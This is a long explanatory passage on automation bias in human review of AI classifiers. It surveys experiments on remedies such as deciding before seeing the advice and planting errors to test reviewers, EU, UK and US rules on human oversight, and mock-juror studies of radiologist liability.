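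An explanation is a more useful safeguard when it helps people check the AI's answer. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but not whether that area contains a tumour. A more useful explanation for a loan officer might identify the missed payment that lowered an applicant's score and link to the bank record, so that she could check whether the payment had really been missed.

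The format of a written explanation also seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Radiologists made the best diagnoses when the model set out its reasoning step by step, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article on HealthManagement.org. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because they can check a reasoning step against the image, while a list gives them little to test. But a language model can also write convincing steps towards a wrong answer.

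### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think about a case before they can accept the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues call such designs cognitive forcing functions. They analysed the choices of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

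Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

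The table shows how people did at identifying the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced commission errors by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong. People still did much better on those meals without any AI.

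The designs made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, apparently because people lost nearly as much by rejecting good suggestions as they gained by rejecting bad ones. The AI was right on about three-quarters of the meals, and the overall figures imply that people got about 72% of those right when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing design. At those rates, a forcing design would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about one case in five. That threshold is a rough estimate, because a small error in the overall figures would change it a lot. Both groups would have done better, at 75%, by copying the AI every time.

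None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so an employer could reasonably choose the one that suits the work. However, the experiment was too small to show that they are equally good.

On five-point scales, participants in the original study rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they rated the task as equally difficult with both. The differences in liking (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) were small enough to be due to chance. These results only partly support Romeo and Conti's report that participants preferred the ordinary designs and found the forcing designs more demanding. Participants who liked or trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction might pick the design that misleads people most.

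How much time a safeguard adds depends on its design. A 30-second wait per case adds 25 minutes to a day of 50 cases. Recording a first answer may take only a few seconds if the professional would have studied the case anyway, but much longer if she had been relying on the machine instead. She can also enter a careless first answer just to see the machine's, and then the record doesn't show her independent judgement.

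Experiments with professionals also suggest that making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer reduces reliance on good advice as well as bad. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In a 2023 study of medical diagnosis that Romeo and Conti review, clinicians were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, but its wrong answers also influenced them more.

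People also need time to reconsider. Another study in the review found that people who had longer to study a case before seeing the AI's suggestion trusted their own judgement more, while people with little time to make a final decision moved closer to the AI. Recording a first answer may therefore achieve little if a reviewer has only a few seconds for each case.

Judging first is already partly routine practice. In the MASAI trial's AI group, radiologists read each mammogram without the software's marks and then looked again with any marks shown, according to Conti and colleagues. This may have limited the harm when the software missed a cancer, because the radiologists had to search the image before seeing any marks. But the trial did not compare this order with any other, so we can't tell how much the order contributed to its good results.

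### Changing what the machine shows

Adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no detectable difference in Buçinca's experiment. Feedback designed to adjust people's trust in an AI didn't help in a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft, either. Confidence figures could tell people which answers to check, but only if they are lower when the AI is wrong, and some of the most dangerous errors come with high confidence.

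A recent randomised trial got a better result by having other models assess the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

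This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants were physicians randomly assigned to groups. But the physicians received both signals together, so we can't tell whether either would have worked alone. The traffic light also gave them new information about which recommendations were wrong. They may have examined the red cases more carefully, or they may have just deferred to the light. Deferring would still raise their scores, but it wouldn't protect them when all the models made the same mistake and the light was green.

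Software can instead withhold its answer when it is unsure. This prevents people from following a weak recommendation, but they can also interpret a blank screen as a signal. Suppose software classifies 10,000 mammograms, of which 60 show cancer, and shows nothing for the cases it is unsure about.

| What the screen shows | Mammograms | Cancers | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 200 | 40 | 20% |
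| Nothing | 1,800 | 16 | 0.9% |
| "Clear" | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% |

A blank screen here means the woman's risk is about one and a half times the average of 0.6%. A radiologist who is used to software that marks only suspicious areas might take it to mean "clear" and underestimate the risk nearly 18-fold. A radiologist who knows the rule could learn to treat every blank as a mild warning. Either way, the software would change how the radiologist reads the mammogram.

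Researchers could measure how a withheld answer influences radiologists by showing two groups the same images without any software output. They would tell one group that the software was switched off and the other that it had withheld its answer. Any difference in recall rates would show the influence. A hospital could also make withheld answers less informative by withholding some at random. It would lose the software's help with those cases but gain an ongoing measure of how radiologists perform without it.

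Routing goes further by changing who decides each case. If software settles the clear cases and people decide the rest without seeing its answer, a wrong recommendation can't mislead them. The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues favoured a similar approach for chest X-rays. But nobody checks the cases the software settles alone, so routing can let through errors that a person might have caught.

The MASAI trial used a more cautious version, in which the software's score determined only whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. But a radiologist who knows she is the only reader also knows that the software did not put the mammogram in the highest-risk group, even if she can't see the score. To remove that clue, a hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of lower-scoring mammograms without telling the first radiologist which ones.

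### Testing the reviewers

An employer can plant mistakes in the machine's output to measure how often its staff catch them. Airport security services already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the image was a test. For a classifier, the employer could attach wrong categories to old cases with known answers. Someone must ensure that no planted error affects a real patient or applicant.

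The number of planted errors determines how precisely the employer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate. If *c* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

For a reviewer who catches 60% of them, this gives:

| Planted errors | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 |
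| 25 | ±19 |
| 50 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |

If a reviewer checks 50 cases a day and one case in 100 contains a planted error, she will take 200 working days to encounter 100 of them. Measuring false flags and missed cases separately, with the same precision for each, would take twice as long. An employer with ten reviewers could estimate the team's average in a tenth of the time, but one person who approves everything might go unnoticed in that average.

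A perfect score on a short test with planted errors is weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. Someone who misses 14% of errors still has about a one in 20 chance of catching 20 in a row. To be similarly confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 5%, the employer would need to see her catch 59 in a row.

The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A reviewer may catch every healthy mammogram with an absurdly high score and still miss subtle cancers that the software left unmarked. Regular tests may also make staff more careful than they would otherwise be, since Parasuraman's participants checked the automation more when its reliability varied. That helps while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the employer stopped them.

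In blind double review, a second person decides a sample of real cases without seeing the classifier's output or the first decision, and an experienced colleague settles any disagreements. If ordinary reviewers agree with the classifier in 97% of cases and blind reviewers agree in 90% of similar cases, seeing the output has probably raised agreement by about seven percentage points. The experienced colleague's verdicts can then show whether the extra agreement made decisions better or worse.

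However, a random sample is a poor way to find rare misses. In the earlier screening example, the 9,154 unflagged mammograms included nine cancers. A blind review of 200 of those mammograms, chosen at random, would have only about a one in five chance of including any of the cancers. Reviewing more cases that scored just below the threshold would find more misses for the same effort, but not those the classifier scored very low.

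Employers need to audit accepted classifications as well as overrides to find the wrong answers that staff accepted. Suppose staff make 10,000 decisions and override the classifier in 200. Checking all 200 overrides tells an auditor nothing about the other 9,800 decisions. If she also checks a random 200 of those and finds six mistakes, her best estimate is about 290 mistakes among the 9,800, although the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 630. Auditing both kinds of decision also avoids giving staff a reason to agree with the classifier just to escape the audit.

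### Matching the remedy to the error

Most of these remedies involve explaining the machine's answer, qualifying it or telling people to check it. They suit commission errors better than omission errors, where the machine has flagged nothing to question. Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to detect an AI's misses than its false alarms. Looking for misses also takes up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

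| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces over-reliance | Errors it can address | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the two errors | Limited: one experiment with students | Commission | A short course; people may reject good advice |
| Practice with an aid that fails | Limited: better checking in the laboratory | Mainly commission | People may expect too many failures |
| Accountability for accuracy | Limited and mixed | Both | May favour whichever decision is easier to defend |
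| Explanations | Many experiments, often with no benefit | Commission, if they make checking easier | May make wrong answers more convincing |
| Deciding first | Moderate: less deference in several experiments, but no consistent gain in accuracy | Both | Time; people may reject good advice |
| Confidence signals from other models | Promising: one randomised trial of physicians | Commission | People may defer to the signal |
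| Withholding answers or routing cases | Indirect: MASAI supports one form of routing overall but did not isolate over-reliance | Commission in cases people decide without the machine's answer | Blanks and routes can be signals; nobody may check what the machine settles |
| Independent second review | Indirect: pairs who shared a screen did no better | Both | Nearly twice the work |
| Planted errors and audits | They measure over-reliance; any reduction is a side effect | Both, if they include unflagged cases | Staff time; many cases needed for a precise result |

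## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

European law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, which gives companies a reason to have a person review the machine's output before it affects anyone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give her side of the case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

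A lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm every output. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an officer routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. An officer's automation bias can therefore make a decision automated in law, even if her employer calls it human and she sincerely believes she is making it.

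### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court went further in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

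The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If the Court of Justice had ruled otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to question, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything.

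The judgment doesn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and officers refuse 980 of them. If other officers would have refused 970 of the same applicants without seeing the score, it added only 10 refusals to the total, but if they would have refused 700, it added 280. The lender's records look the same in both cases, and a regulator who sees only the 98% refusal rate has good reason to suspect that the officers' review is a formality.

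To show otherwise, a bank needs evidence of what its officers contribute, such as a sample of decisions they made without the score. Telling officers to override more often would lower the 98% without improving any decision. Requiring a manager's signature for every override, as some suppliers in the Credit2B experiment did, also weakens the bank's claim that officers have the authority to change the outcome.

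The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a similar test to the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to assess things like a person's reliability or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on particular kinds of case.

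Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations may automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A UK lender whose officers approve every score without reading it may therefore be able to continue, as long as it treats the decisions as automated and offers these safeguards. Neither the UK nor the EU rule explicitly requires the person who intervenes to judge the case before seeing the score.

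### Complaints about removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically. When someone complains about a removal, Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

Having a person review every complaint is feasible even on a large scale. Users contested 165 million decisions over two years, or about 226,000 a day. If a moderator spent two minutes on each, that would take about 940 eight-hour shifts a day across all the platforms. But the Act doesn't set a minimum review time, and "supervision" may not mean that someone reads every complaint. The Act also doesn't require platforms to hide the classifier's label or the first decision from the person handling the complaint.

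### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act deals with automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out as amended to July 2026, applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

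- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles put the legal duty on companies, not on the individual reviewer.

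The evidence suggests that people can have the awareness of automation bias that the law asks for and still make the errors it causes, as Skitka's students and the physicians in the Pakistani trial did after training. Interpreting output correctly, which the law also asks for, is harder than it looks because how likely a flag is to be correct depends on how common the condition is. The power to override an output helps only if the reviewer can tell when the output is wrong.

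Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the division of responsibility between providers and deployers. They argue that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and question whether the law should require only awareness. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but it can't stop a bank from penalising overrides or a hospital from giving radiologists too many scans to read. Article 26 covers some of these problems with the words "authority" and "support", but neither word specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

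It is also unclear how a regulator would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that staff attended a course and that the screen has an override button. The Pakistani physicians would have passed the training item. An experiment with planted errors would show much more but take far longer. Companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

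Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because a second person helped little when Skitka's participants worked in pairs. Even so, the resemblance that the software selected for may mislead both officers if they compare the same pair of photographs. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

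### When the duties begin

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The date they take effect now depends on where the Act lists the AI system.

| Use | Place in the AI Act | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individuals' creditworthiness | Annex III, a list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
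| AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | Annex I, a list of product safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Content moderation | Not listed as a high-risk use | None |

The date for medical devices may still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical device rules and amend the list in Annex I. The July amendment left medical devices in Section A of that list, where the AI Act applies directly. Products in Section B mostly follow their own industry's rules instead.

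Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. If a private lender's scoring model is already in use when the duties begin, the duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore still use an old model in 2028 without meeting Article 14, although the GDPR would still apply to its decisions. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

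The July amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people who worked with AI knew enough about it, and now they must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The more specific requirement that high-risk systems have trained and competent overseers remains.

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the deployers' duties. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss from the time of the amendment, describes draft Commission guidelines on the preliminary question of which systems count as high-risk. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

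### American rules on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when it decides which medical software to regulate. Congress exempted some advisory software for health professionals from medical device rules. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

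Software that analyses medical images or heart tracings, such as systems that mark mammograms or interpret ECGs, can't qualify for exemption from device regulation. Software that suggests treatments from a patient's records may qualify, but only if its maker intends doctors to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends telling doctors what data the software needs, how it was built and tested, and whether any of the patient's information is missing.

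The FDA warns that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and that the bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from routine records may be exempt, but one that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours is not.

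The FDA cites a single paper from 2004 to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias, and the evidence on time pressure is more mixed than the guidance suggests. But the rule makes sense even if urgency doesn't increase the bias, because a doctor who has no time to review a recommendation can't correct it.

The FDA has relaxed its policy on software that gives one answer. According to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the earlier guidance warned that a single output, rather than a list of options, could cause automation bias. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revision removed automation bias from the test of whether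 software merely supports a doctor's decision. The 29 January text still discusses automation bias under the requirement for independent review.

This change may not matter much for automation bias. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A greater weakness is that the exemption depends on what the maker intends and what information the maker supplies. A doctor can have all the documents the FDA recommends and still accept the software's answer without opening any of them.

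### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit law doesn't require a human reviewer. But under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons given for a refusal must be the real ones. They must be factors that the scoring system scored, if it led to the refusal, or factors that the reviewer actually considered, if a person made the decision. A loan officer who defers to a low score and then looks through the file for a plausible explanation may give the applicant a false reason, even if everything she writes about the file is true.

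When a denial notice accurately states the reason, the applicant can catch an error that the officer missed. If it cites a missed payment, for example, she can produce the bank record showing that she paid. But she can't easily challenge a model that gives too much weight to a true fact, and the notice doesn't tell her whether the officer would have approved her without the score.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules the AI

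Liability law affects reviewers more directly than any of these rules, because a patient can sue the doctor who made the decision. Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might react to AI.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but a radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse.

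Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports how mock jurors judged a radiologist after reading one of two versions of a case. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan before receiving the AI's result and again afterwards, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. If half the participants read each version, the margin of error on this gap of about 22 percentage points is roughly 11 points, so the second reading probably made a real difference.

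Jurors also seem to judge a doctor more harshly if the AI found what she missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a missed brain bleed or a missed chest abnormality. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

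| Missed condition | Found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged it | Found the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

A radiologist who knew these figures would have a reason to agree with the AI whatever it showed. If she dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to be ill, her disagreement with the AI counts against her. If she accepts a false flag, it usually leads to an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to result in a lawsuit. This encourages commission errors, and two radiologists in the aneurysm study described such legal pressure. Agreeing with the AI when it marks nothing also offers some protection, which could encourage omission errors.

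These experiments don't show that doctors respond in this way. The participants also read a short summary on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or debating the case with other jurors. A finding that a doctor breached the duty of care is only part of a malpractice case, since the patient must also prove that the breach caused harm. Every participant judged a case in which the radiologist was wrong, but most flags dismissed in screening are false alarms, which don't lead to lawsuits.

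Hospitals could reduce the pressure to agree by recording how often their software is wrong. When mock jurors in the earlier experiment learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result might also protect a radiologist from liability, although the mock jurors weren't judging whether it improved diagnoses.

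### Does a reviewer protect the public or the system?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules on human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An agency can then more easily justify using a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When the reviewer misses one, she gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm or the company that built it.

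An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. The mock-jury experiments partly support Green's point about blame, since many participants faulted a radiologist for failing to do better than the software. But the experiments don't show whether participants would have blamed the hospital or the developer instead if asked.

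Whether an oversight rule does harm depends largely on what an agency would do without it. Suppose staff working alone make 300 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, an algorithm makes 500, and reviewers correct 100 of those without adding any. Requiring review reduces mistakes from 500 to 400 if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, but raises them from 300 to 400 if the agency adopted the algorithm only because review made it acceptable.

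Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both claims. This demands more than awareness of automation bias. It would also delay useful systems, and an agency that tests its reviewers in an experiment may still find that they check less carefully after a year of routine work.

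The main reply to Green is that even an unreliable reviewer gives people a way to get errors corrected. A reviewer can consider facts missing from an algorithm's data by listening to an explanation or looking at a document. Bank records cleared Angela Lipps after facial recognition had led police to her, and hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose risk scores were wrongly low. Platforms reversed 30% of the moderation decisions that users contested. Removing people from these decisions because they often defer to the algorithm would also remove the corrections they do make.

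This reply is most convincing for appeals, where the reviewer receives new evidence and a specific claim to check. It is weaker for routine approval, where the reviewer has much the same information that the machine was given and no reason to doubt its classification. Appeals can fail too. The father whose medical photographs Google flagged lost his appeal even after the police had cleared him. Appeals also can't help a woman whose cancer both the software and the radiologist have missed, because she doesn't know there is anything to contest.
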